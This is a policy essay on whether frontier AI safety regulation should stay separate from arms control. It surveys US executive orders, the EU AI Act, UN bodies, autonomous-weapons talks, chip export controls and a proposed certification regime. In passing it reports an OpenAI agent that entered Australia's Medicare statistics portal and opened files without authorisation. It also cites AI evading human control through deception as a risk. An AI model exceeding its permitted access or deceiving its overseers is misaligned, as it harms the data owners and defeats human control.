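# Dual-use frontier AI: should safety regulation be kept separate from arms control?

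## What frontier AI, dual use, safety regulation and arms control mean

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that developers build on them. These models are dual-use because civilian and military organisations can run the same model on the same chips for their own purposes. For dangerous technology, governments already have safety regulation, which obliges companies to prevent accidents and misuse, and arms control, which commits states to limit military capabilities. People dispute whether frontier AI should come under one of these, both or neither, and part of the dispute is about what the terms mean.

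Claude Mythos, a model from the US developer Anthropic, is an example. Staff at Epic Systems used Mythos to test MyChart, the company's software that lets patients in the United States see their medical records. They found that certain configurations could let someone view records without appearing in an audit trail, as PYMNTS reported in *Epic's AI Security Test Exposes Untraceable Patient Data Access*. Hospitals and clinics manage more than 320 million records with MyChart, according to Infobae's *Una IA de Anthropic descubre fallas en un sistema de salud* (2026). Neither Epic nor its chief executive claimed that an attack or leak had taken place.

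The National Security Agency (NSA), the signals-intelligence arm of the US Department of Defense, reportedly uses the same model for offensive operations. According to the Financial Times, as summarised in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*, about half a dozen Anthropic engineers are working at the agency to adapt Mythos, which could help it break into networks in China or Iran. It is not clear whether the engineers take part in live operations. Most of the work is the same for hospital security staff, who look for a flaw to close it, as for an intelligence service that wants to use the flaw to get in. Mythos is not the only model of this kind. *Google says new Gemini model found critical flaw in hospital software* (Bruce, 2026) reports a similar claim from Google for its Gemini 4 Argon.

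### Weights, training compute and open-weight release

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, estimate that five to ten US firms produce frontier systems and that a system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Developers spend this money to produce a set of weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its outputs, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, distinguishes between the weights after initial training, the weights at intermediate checkpoints, and the weights of fine-tuned models, which have been trained further for a particular purpose. One model can therefore exist in several versions, some civilian and some military.

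In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's weights for anyone to download and cannot recall the copies afterwards. The best open models are less than a year behind the frontier, according to Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking*. If that gap holds, a capability that a developer now reserves for selected partners could be available to anyone in about a year.

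Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Lawmakers like to use it as a trigger for rules because it can be stated as a number and depends on chips and data centres, which are easier to trace than software. The usual threshold is 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that this threshold identifies the dangerous models. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that performs better when it has more computing time to work on an answer, along with the much smaller o1-mini. The smaller model beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although its training compute was almost certainly below the threshold. Training compute is also hard to count. For instance, it is unclear whether to include the computation that produced synthetic training data, or a failed run that engineers had to restart.

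### The two senses of "dual use"

In export control, "dual use" describes goods, software and technology with both civilian and military applications. The term has this meaning in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among 42 countries, and the Centre for Future Generations' *Double-edged tech* applies the same meaning to AI. This definition depends on who uses the technology, so a laser is dual-use because both factories and armies want it. Wassenaar also covers some software but excludes software that is generally available to the public, and it is hard to say whether that exclusion applies to open-weight models.

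Biologists and security engineers often use "dual-use" more broadly, for work that can do good or harm whoever does it. The Centre for Future Generations cites a US policy on pathogen research under which research is dual-use, even without military involvement, if it might affect public health, crops, animals, the environment or national security. The Ploughshares Monitor's *The dilemma of dual-use AI* (2023) gives the example of a drug-discovery model that suggested 40,000 possible biochemical weapons in six hours, but acknowledges that AI weapons are still difficult to develop, for armies as well as for non-state groups.

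The hospital sector's example is Cobalt Strike, a program that simulates intrusions so that defenders can practise against them. Attackers have used it against healthcare organisations and others since 2012, and industry made little progress against them until a joint effort in 2023. Health-ISAC, through which healthcare organisations share information about threats, has warned that attackers could misuse Mythos in the same way, as TechTarget's *Health-ISAC* reports.

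Whether a use of AI is military is a separate question from whether it is harmful. An army that repairs its own networks with a model is using it for a military purpose that is mostly protective, while a gang that uses one to extort money from a hospital causes harm with no military purpose. An export-licensing officer wants to know who will receive a product and a safety regulator wants to know what could go wrong with it, so they may reach different conclusions about the same product.

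US policy joined the two senses in 2023. In the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), President Joe Biden gave a "dual-use foundation model" five characteristics. It is a model that

1. has had training on broad data;
2. generally uses self-supervision, which means that it learns from the data without human labels;
3. contains at least tens of billions of parameters;
4. is applicable across a wide range of contexts; and
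5. performs at a high level, or could easily be modified to do so, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

The order gives three examples of such tasks: making it substantially easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful offensive cyber operations by finding and exploiting vulnerabilities automatically; and evading human control through deception. None of them mentions armed forces. The first concerns non-experts, the second fits a criminal as well as a state, and the third may involve no ill-intentioned person at all. So the order's term "dual-use" comes from export control, but most of its content comes from the broader sense of the term. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against misuse.

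The duties that followed were mixed in the same way. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a statute for mobilising industry, but gave the Commerce Department the task of making developers report their training plans, their protection of the weights and the results of red-team tests, which attack a model to find its flaws. Until the department set its own criteria, the duties applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. They also covered computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would take about eleven and a half days to reach the threshold for a general model.

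President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The revocation removed the phrase, but Trump's *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) keeps the mixture of purposes. It creates the category of "covered frontier model" and has the director of the NSA decide which models belong in it, using classified tests of cyber capability. It also directs civilian agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities gain access to these models where appropriate. Developers take part voluntarily, and the order rules out any reading that would authorise mandatory licensing. The Congressional Research Service likens the category to the dual-use goods on the Wassenaar lists.

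CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House finalised the testing framework in August 2026 but did not publish it. Semafor's *View*, an opinion column, suggests this may be because seeing a model early gives the government a head start in offensive as well as defensive cyber capability. The same test shows how much damage a model could do to a hospital and how useful it would be to the NSA.

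### Three kinds of danger

Safety regulation is best suited to accidents, meaning harm that nobody intended. The severe form is loss of control, in which a system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. A mild case occurred in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, entered the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system, and opened files without authorisation. Infobae reports that the authorities found no sign that it had viewed medical histories or personal data. OpenAI detected the intrusion in August, and the Australian agency in charge received notice by email to a general mailbox on 10 September. Regulators in other industries deal with such events through pre-release tests, duties of care and deadlines for reporting incidents.

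Misuse by criminals or terrorists calls for both safety regulation and non-proliferation. Safety regulation can require developers to monitor for abuse and to train their models to refuse certain requests. Non-proliferation tries to stop criminals and terrorists from getting the capability at all, through export controls and protection of the model weights. It can also target states. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, a measure that the Centre for Future Generations distinguishes from a multilateral framework for reducing risk.

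Diplomats developed arms control to deal with deliberate use by states. If the NSA uses Mythos to break into a Chinese network, the model has not malfunctioned and no criminal has stolen anything. The model might pass a safety inspection, and officials in Beijing would still have as much reason to fear it as before. Better safety engineering could even worry them more, since a more reliable model makes a more reliable weapon. A binding limit on the US government would help them, but they would probably get one only by accepting a limit themselves.

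Real events may not fit under just one of these headings. If the OpenAI agent had entered the network of a rival's defence ministry, officials there would have seen an American system inside their files and heard nothing from the company for about three months. They could reasonably have mistaken the accident for an attack. If an AI model helped someone make a chemical weapon, the matter would concern both the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons and AI regulators, and the Centre for Future Generations finds it unclear which would act first.

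### Safety regulation and arms control compared

California's Senate Bill 1047 of 2024, which the governor vetoed, is an example of safety regulation for frontier AI. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have had to submit plans for testing and for preventing "critical harms", which the bill defined as certain outcomes with mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. They would also have had to take reasonable care, and the state's attorney general could have sued for damages if their failure to do so caused such a harm. The nearest counterparts in arms control are the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, under which governments accept obligations and international inspectors check declared sites.

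| | Safety regulation | Arms control |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Developers and deployers, mostly companies | States, including their armed forces |
| Who enforces it | A regulator, backed by courts | The other parties, sometimes with an international inspectorate |
| What inspectors examine | Safety plans, test results, security measures, incident reports | Weapons, materials and facilities, and signs of undeclared ones |
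| What counts as a breach | Failure to test, report or take reasonable care | Possession, development or use beyond the agreed limit |
| What makes parties comply | Fines, damages, loss of the right to sell | Restraint by the other side, and fear of exposure, sanctions or an arms race |

The last row probably matters most. A company that breaks a safety rule faces a court with power over it, while a state that breaks a treaty faces other states, which can protest, impose sanctions or drop their own restraint. A state is also unlikely to accept a limit unless it can check whether its rivals keep theirs. Regulators can demand internal documents from a company, whereas treaty inspectors see what the parties have agreed to show them.

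Lawmakers who choose safety regulation must still decide what it applies to. SB 1047 tied its duties to models, and other bills tie them to particular uses. Ball and Ramakrishnan would tie them to large developers, with a trigger such as annual spending on AI research. This choice affects whether the regulation covers military work, because a rule about uses can exclude military ones by not listing them, while a rule about companies would cover their work for the armed forces unless lawmakers wrote an exemption.

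### Four positions, and what "separate" can mean

Supporters of a separate civilian regime would bind companies to safety rules now and leave military AI to the armed forces' own rules or to later talks. Supporters of a single binding regime would hold military and civilian developers to the same limits because they believe a dangerous model remains dangerous whoever runs it. A third group would create two formally linked regimes, one for civilian safety and one for military capabilities. Others would rely on national rules and confidence-building measures instead of arms control. These measures are voluntary steps, such as hotlines and notifications, that reduce misunderstanding without limiting capabilities.

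People who call for separation may mean different things. They may mean separate technology, with one set of models for civilian customers and another for the armed forces. The NSA's adapted Mythos might count as a step in that direction, although it shares its origin with the version that Epic tested. How far the technology can be separated depends on what the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe call distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily military uses can be told from civilian ones, and integration is how far a technology has spread through both the armed forces and the economy.

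With separate institutions, one body would test models for public safety and another would assess their military value. Executive Order 14409 instead combines these roles by having the head of a military intelligence agency decide which models need special handling before their civilian release. With separate negotiations, one group of diplomats would discuss accidents and misuse, and another would discuss weapons. Ministers at the 2024 Seoul AI summit did not fully separate these subjects, since their statement on AI safety referred to the conventions on chemical and biological weapons.

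Separate laws are the easiest of the four to arrange. A legislature can write a general safety statute and add a military exemption, a clause that excludes defence and national-security activity, even when the regulated and exempt activities involve the same models, chips and company.

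## Where existing rules separate civilian from military AI

Much existing law already separates civilian from military AI. The EU's AI Act, the Council of Europe's AI convention and the UN's scientific panel on AI exclude military activity, while the UN General Assembly's 2024 resolution on military AI excludes civilian activity. These exclusions are worded differently, and when a model serves both hospitals and an intelligence agency, the wording determines who must comply with which rules.

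### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act puts duties on companies that sell AI systems or general-purpose AI models in the EU, and on organisations that use the systems. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems "where and in so far" as their sale or use is "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a ministry or a private contractor carries out the work. The same paragraph leaves national security to the member states.

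Negotiators settled this wording in the last stage of talks between the EU institutions, according to Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception*. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* amended the Act in July 2026 to simplify several of its obligations, but left the military exclusion unchanged.

The word "exclusively" raises the question of systems with more than one use. The answer is in the EU AI Act's *Recital 24*. A recital is an explanatory paragraph at the start of an EU law, which courts use to interpret the articles but which creates no duties itself. It deals with these cases:

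| Situation | Does the Act apply? | Who must ensure compliance |
|---|---|---|
| A company sells a system only for military use | No | Nobody |
| An organisation uses a military system for civilian, humanitarian or police work, even temporarily | Yes | That organisation, unless the system already complies |
| A company sells one system for both military and civilian use | Yes, but the armed forces' own use stays outside | The company |
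| Armed forces use a system that a company sells for civilian purposes | Not to the military use | Nobody, for that use |

Suppose a defence company builds a triage system for army field hospitals. The EU AI Act does not apply while only the army uses it. If a civilian hospital borrows the system for a week after an earthquake, the hospital becomes responsible for making sure it complies with the Act. If a civilian hospital's triage system instead goes to the army, the Act does not apply to it for as long as the army uses it.

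The recital justifies the exclusion partly because public international law is, in its view, the better framework for AI in the use of lethal force and other military activities. This argument would be more convincing if international law had rules specific to military AI, but so far states have only agreed to keep working on such rules. For national security, the recital relies on the EU treaties, which make national security the sole responsibility of each member state.

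National security is also hard to tell from public security, which the Act does cover. According to Verfassungsblog, this will probably cause legal uncertainty, and existing case law may narrow the exception. A surveillance system could be exempt when an intelligence service runs it and regulated when the police do, even if both are looking for the same suspect.

The military exclusion mentions only AI systems, while the research exclusions in the same article mention both systems and models. A model is what the developer trains, and a system is the product that someone builds around it. On a literal reading, a company that sells a general-purpose model in the EU therefore keeps its duties for the model, even if a defence ministry is one of the customers. A model that a company trains for one army and never puts on the market would probably fall outside those duties anyway, because they apply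 only to models sold or otherwise released in the EU.

### The Council of Europe convention and US state laws

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The treaty binds states that ratify it to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public authorities, or companies acting for them, use AI. They must also address the risks from other private use.

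Article 3 of the convention treats defence and national security differently. Matters relating to national defence, such as an army's use of a frontier model, are outside the convention. A state does not have to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, such as an intelligence service's use of a model, on the understanding that those activities comply with international law, including human-rights law, and respect democratic institutions. It is unclear which clause would cover an agency like the NSA, which gathers intelligence and belongs to a defence department.

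US state laws have a much narrower exclusion. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to report critical safety incidents to the state. The largest developers must also publish how they manage catastrophic risk, such as the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage in a single incident. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes the "lawful activity of the federal government". New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 and closely follows California's approach.

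California's law applies to a model even if the armed forces use it. Anthropic therefore has to assess the catastrophic risks of a model it also supplies to the NSA, but it can ignore the risks from the NSA's lawful operations. A state could hardly go further, since the US constitution largely prevents states from regulating federal agencies.

### The UN's civilian bodies

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up two bodies on AI through a resolution adopted without a vote. The resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), limits both to "the non-military domain". The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity and publish an annual summary of the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of up to two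 days for governments, companies and others, first in Geneva in 2026 and then in New York in 2027.

The limit became stricter during the negotiations. In June 2025 the UN (2025) published a draft resolution that "focuses on" AI in the non-military domain and does not cover the development or use of AI for military purposes. The sentence setting this limit did not mention the future work of the Panel or the Dialogue. A revised draft in July extended the limit to "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue", and the Assembly kept this version.

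The panel can therefore probably examine whether a model would help a terrorist make a pathogen, since terrorism is not ordinarily considered a military purpose. Assessing what an army could do with the same model would exceed its mandate. The Dialogue has a similar difficulty because its agenda includes safe and trustworthy AI systems and the development of open AI models, which armies can download as easily as universities can. Governments may return to this limit at the Assembly's eighty-second session, which begins in 2027, when they are due to review the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that called for both bodies. They may then decide whether and how to continue them.

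Governments that disagree about most of AI governance still accept, or at least propose, excluding military AI from civilian rules. In November 2026 the UN General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and financial questions, voted 79 to 57 for a Russian draft that opposes the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and companies. The draft explicitly excludes military applications, according to *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Sputnik reports 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports 47 and attributes the objections to the United States and the European Union. The two sides disagreed about the UN's role in AI and about sharing technology with developing countries. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December.

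### The UN resolution on military AI

The UN General Assembly handles military AI through its First Committee, which deals with disarmament. In December 2024 the Assembly adopted the resolution *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024), which concerns the whole life cycle of AI capabilities "applied in the military domain", from early design through testing, procurement and use to decommissioning. The resolution "does not cover" AI in the civilian domain.

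A general-purpose model does not fit neatly under either the 2024 or the 2025 resolution, although together they seem to cover all civilian and military AI. If an army buys a model that a company trained for all its customers, the purchase clearly belongs to the military domain. The training may belong there too, because the resolution on military AI includes design and development, but the model had no military application when the company trained it.

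The 2024 resolution also asks for very little. It affirms that existing international law applies to military AI, encourages states to assess the implications and exchange views, and asks the Secretary-General to collect their opinions in a report. The report was to concentrate on subjects other than lethal autonomous weapons, which already had a separate forum. The resolution's preamble mentions the dangers of an arms race, miscalculation and proliferation to non-state groups, but the resolution does not limit any capability, and resolutions of this kind do not bind states.

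### Autonomous weapons

That forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols restrict or prohibit particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Lethal autonomous weapons are systems that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. This definition depends on what the weapon does, and Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that some autonomous weapons use no AI.

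Parties to the CCW have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. Before the treaty's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026, a group of governmental experts reached consensus on the elements of a possible instrument but left open whether it would be binding. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 states supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters. The CCW takes decisions by consensus, so a single objection can block a proposal.

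The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. The experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and insisted that a binding instrument remained possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate and reminded governments that 163 states had called for negotiations a month earlier in the First Committee. The gap between that number and the outcome shows how much the choice of forum matters, since a majority can pass a resolution in the General Assembly but cannot impose a protocol in the CCW.

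Even a binding protocol would cover only a small part of what armed forces do with frontier AI. It would apply to a model that chooses targets for a drone, but probably not to one that drafts war plans or summarises intercepted messages, or to the reported use of Mythos to break into foreign networks.

### Military AI declarations outside the UN

In 2023, the Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Their declarations cover a broader range of military AI than the CCW talks, including decision support and intelligence, but none is binding. At the first summit, in The Hague, the United States and China both supported a call to action. China did not endorse the declaration of the 2024 summit in Seoul. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a set of principles. Britain, France,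 Germany and Ukraine signed, but the United States and China did not.

The two largest AI powers share one commitment. After meeting in Lima in November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is not a treaty and includes no means of checking compliance.

The commitment is also narrow, covering only the decision to use a nuclear weapon. Either side could still let an AI model interpret the warning data its president relies on. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Colin Kahl, a former US defence official, responds to Sisson and proposes adding a mutual pledge not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command and communications. The AI dialogue and incident channel that Washington announced after talks with Beijing in September 2026 do not limit military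 AI.

### Chip export controls

Export controls affect both civilian and military AI. US restrictions on exports to China cover advanced AI chips and some of the machines and software needed to design and make them. Japan and the Netherlands, which also supply advanced chip-making equipment, added their own restrictions in 2023, and China retaliated by limiting exports of rare earth materials, according to the Centre for Future Generations.

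US officials justified the export controls on chips mainly by citing China's military modernisation, but the restrictions depend on a chip's performance and also apply to civilian buyers. A Chinese hospital group needs a licence to buy a restricted processor, just as a weapons laboratory does. Regulators made the rules this broad because a chip sold to a civilian data centre can later be used for military work.

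The controls are non-proliferation measures, so they do not limit what the US armed forces do with the same chips. Washington can also change the controls on its own. In January 2026, the Commerce Department agreed to consider exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. Enforcement is another weakness. In an opinion column, *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, Mahmood (2026) claims that most of China's computing power comes from US chips that buyers have smuggled in or use remotely.

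Controls on the models themselves are weaker still. None of the main multilateral control lists explicitly includes advanced AI models. Several, such as those of the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Missile Technology Control Regime, include software for weapon development, and the Centre for Future Generations thinks this might cover some AI models indirectly. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In May 2025, before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

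### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the term that Trump ordered federal agencies to use for AI on the same day, and Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that for now it means the same thing in law. The Accord is one page long and voluntary, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, also notes. Each company promises

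1. internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended;
2. an internal team that checks these controls;
3. assessments by an independent external auditor or evaluator; and
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the findings and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

The controls are to cover "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), which quotes much of the document. They must also ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems "in unintended ways".

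The quoted commitments contain no military exemption. They apply to a company's models during training and deployment, so on a literal reading they cover a model that the company adapts for the NSA. But they concern whether a model does what its developer intends, and an intelligence agency that uses a model to break into a foreign network does so deliberately. Mahmood correctly objects that the Accord leaves out autonomous weapons and AI-powered drones and is not legally binding, although a one-page promise by companies could not have limited what states do with weapons.

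It is unclear how strict the audits will be. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not name a common auditor or testing method. The Accord leaves the companies to develop standards together. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) describes the arrangement as self-policing. The executives of Microsoft and Palantir attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Both companies are important suppliers to the US armed forces.

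By early December 2026 the Accord had set deadlines but produced few results. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that at a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have their board committees review compliance by the same date. According to the Accord, it may make sense to turn these steps into law later. Even without a law, Arnold & Porter expect such commitments to influence what courts and regulators consider reasonable conduct, including by companies that did not sign.

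The government's side of this work is not clearly civilian. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that Trump put Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of the new force. As with the NSA's role under Executive Order 14409, an intelligence official leads work that also concerns public safety.

### What no instrument covers

Suppose a defence ministry trains a frontier model with its own staff in its own data centre. None of these instruments would oblige it to test the model for loss of control, protect the weights from theft or tell a regulator if the model escaped. The laws of war would restrict how the ministry uses the model in an attack, but they do little to cover an accident during training. If the model entered a hospital's network in another country, as the OpenAI agent entered the Medicare portal, that country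 could protest under general international law, but it would first have to find out whose model it was.

Perhaps more often, a company would train the model for the ministry, and then some rules might apply. California's law could apply to the company as a developer, though it would not count risks from the federal government's lawful activity. The Accord would cover the company if it had signed. Outside the United States, the company might have no comparable duty. The EU AI Act would not apply to a system supplied exclusively for defence, and a contractor in China or Russia would answer only to its own government.

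The rules on military AI deal with particular uses or set out general principles. No agreement in force limits how capable a military model may be or how much computation a state may use to train one, and none requires a state to tell others that such a model exists.

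## The case for a separate civilian safety regime

A separate civilian regime would leave military models without international rules for some time. Its supporters accept this because they expect serious harm to come from companies' models first, and because they think governments can regulate companies much sooner than they can agree to limit their armed forces. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed version of this position. Most of its twelve co-authors worked at universities and research institutes, and two worked at Microsoft.

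"International Governance of Civilian AI: A Jurisdictional Certification Approach" proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would check whether countries regulate frontier AI properly. Countries that passed could trade freely in AI products and the parts needed to make them, and countries that failed could not.

### How certification would work

The IAIO would first agree minimum standards with national regulators. Trager and colleagues would begin with threats to public safety, because they think states can agree on these even if they disagree about privacy or free expression. Each country would then write the standards into its own law. One way to do this is to require three kinds of licence:

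1. **Models.** A developer needs a licence to train and release a model above a compute threshold, for example 10^24 operations. It must describe the training method, data and hardware to the regulator in advance, and the developer or a third party must test the model for risks.
2. **Companies.** A developer that uses more than a certain amount of computation must show that its systems are secure and that it has followed the rules in the past.
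3. **Data centres.** An operator with more than about 1,000 advanced chips must account for the chips it buys, protect models from theft, turn away unlicensed developers and report customers who train frontier models.

The example threshold is one hundredth of the one in California's law, so it would cover many more models, but regulators would have to adjust it as training methods improve.

The IAIO would certify jurisdictions (countries or other territories with their own regulators) rather than issue these licences itself. It would first check that a jurisdiction had adopted the standards and could enforce them. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that combats money laundering, already judges countries in this way and publishes lists of those with weak controls. A country without enough experts could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies, but would still impose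 any penalties itself.

Certifying countries instead of companies is mainly meant to protect secrets. An international inspector at OpenAI or Anthropic might learn how to build a frontier model and take that knowledge home. Only the company's own government would see such details, and the proposed International AI Organization (IAIO) would examine that government's oversight. Trager and colleagues also expect national regulators to respond faster than the UN Security Council, to which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) refers violations of nuclear safeguards.

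Members would enforce the certificates through trade, by refusing imports whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified jurisdiction. For example, if a hospital wanted to buy a scanner from a manufacturer in a certified country, but the scanner's software relied on a model that another company had trained in an uncertified one, customs officials would have to turn the scanner away. They would need to know where the model came from, and Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods.

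Members could also withhold specialised chips and other inputs from uncertified jurisdictions. Certification would probably be necessary to buy these chips but not sufficient, since exporting governments could still refuse for other reasons. China could therefore adopt every standard and still not receive the most advanced US chips. It would gain access to foreign markets for its AI products, but without the chips, China, whose membership matters most to Washington, would have less reason to join.

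In a stricter version, a country could obtain a certificate only if its law contained these trade restrictions. States often fail to punish a violator because each hopes others will bear the cost. Under this version, a state that wanted to avoid punishing a violator would have to change its law and risk its certificate. But this version would be harder to start and could collapse if a country with a major market left.

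Some evidence suggests that trade pressure works. Trager and colleagues cite a study finding that treaties with a trade component are much more likely to achieve their economic and social aims. They also report that the share of countries complying with the FATF's recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, but caution that it is hard to measure whether money laundering fell as a result.

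Harack (2024) points out in *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* that the design does not require a treaty. A few governments could create the IAIO as an independent non-profit and admit others later. This would avoid ratification, which can take years, but an organisation founded by a few rich countries would have to work hard to persuade everyone else that it was fair.

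### Reasons for leaving out the military

Trager and colleagues do not think military AI is less dangerous. They write that competition between armed forces can be much more severe than competition between companies, and that states behind in the race may have the strongest incentives to cut corners on safety. They want governments to work on military AI in parallel, but give three reasons for putting civilian AI first:

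- Private companies build most of the leading models. In 2022 the US government invested about $3 billion in AI, while US companies invested about $47 billion.
- Governments were already discussing civilian rules and had working models for them in other industries, such as civil aviation and shipping.
- Arms control is slow and often fails, so civilian rules should not have to wait for it.

In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a shorter summary, Trager, Kreps and Harack say only that they expect military and intelligence systems to need a distinct approach. Neither text relies on the secrecy of military programmes, perhaps the most obvious reason for treating them separately.

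Trager and colleagues also argue that civilian rules would eventually help make military AI safer, because armed forces buy much of their technology from civilian suppliers, civilian standards could become the norm for judging military systems, and regulators would gain experience with monitoring. The argument about suppliers is the most convincing. If Anthropic had to fix a flaw in Mythos before selling it to hospitals, the fix would probably reach the NSA's version too. It is less clear that a defence ministry would accept civilian standards for a model it had trained itself.

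The proposal defines civilian AI in two conflicting ways. In one place, Trager and colleagues separate civilian from military AI by the context in which it is used. In another, they count all AI as civilian unless the state directs its development for sensitive work such as defence or espionage. Anthropic built Mythos as a commercial product, so it is civilian by the second definition, but the NSA's reported use of it to break into foreign networks is not civilian by the first.

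Defining civilian AI by who builds it would make the regime much stronger, because a company would need a licence for its model whoever the customers were. It would also give governments a reason to move sensitive training into their own laboratories, beyond the regulator's reach. Defining it by use would again raise the problem of telling civilian uses from military ones, and critics object that any exemption for military use defeats the rules.

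### Testing the argument against 2025 and 2026

The general case for separation assumes that states will not open their military programmes to inspection, that rivals want to avoid accidents even while they compete, that companies lead AI development, and that regulators can act during the years it takes to negotiate a treaty. Events since 2023 support some of these assumptions better than others.

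**States will not open their military programmes.** Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman on why states resist inspection. A state has to reveal enough to show it is complying, but what it reveals may expose weaknesses a rival could exploit. Recent practice fits this explanation. The White House has not even published its framework for testing commercial models, and neither the United States nor China signed the non-binding principles on military AI at the 2026 summit in A Coruña. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) omits defence altogether, partly because governments often do not publish their defence rules, which leaves outsiders unable to tell whether those rules exist.

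States have allowed such inspections before, so the premise is too strong if it means that they never do. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how inspectors enforced the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz find no comparable measurement for AI, where researchers cannot yet look inside a model and prove to every expert's satisfaction what it will do. States may therefore be refusing inspections because no safe method exists, and their position could change if someone developed one.

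**Rivals want to avoid accidents even while they compete.** Trager and colleagues argue that a serious AI accident in one country could turn the public and investors against the industry everywhere. They base this on the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. The great powers also share an interest in keeping dangerous capabilities away from smaller groups. The new US-Chinese AI dialogue and incident channel suggest that both governments recognize some of this common interest. But they have not agreed to common safety standards, which would be a much larger commitment than a channel for reporting accidents.

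The fear of falling behind can also outweigh an interest in avoiding accidents. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) examines how competition between the United States and China could affect international stability. In his chapter, Miles Brundage warns that rivalry leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety, and says this is already visible among companies. Two governments may both prefer a slower and safer race, but each may still hurry because it does not trust the other to slow down. Common standards could help, but only if each side believed the other was following them.

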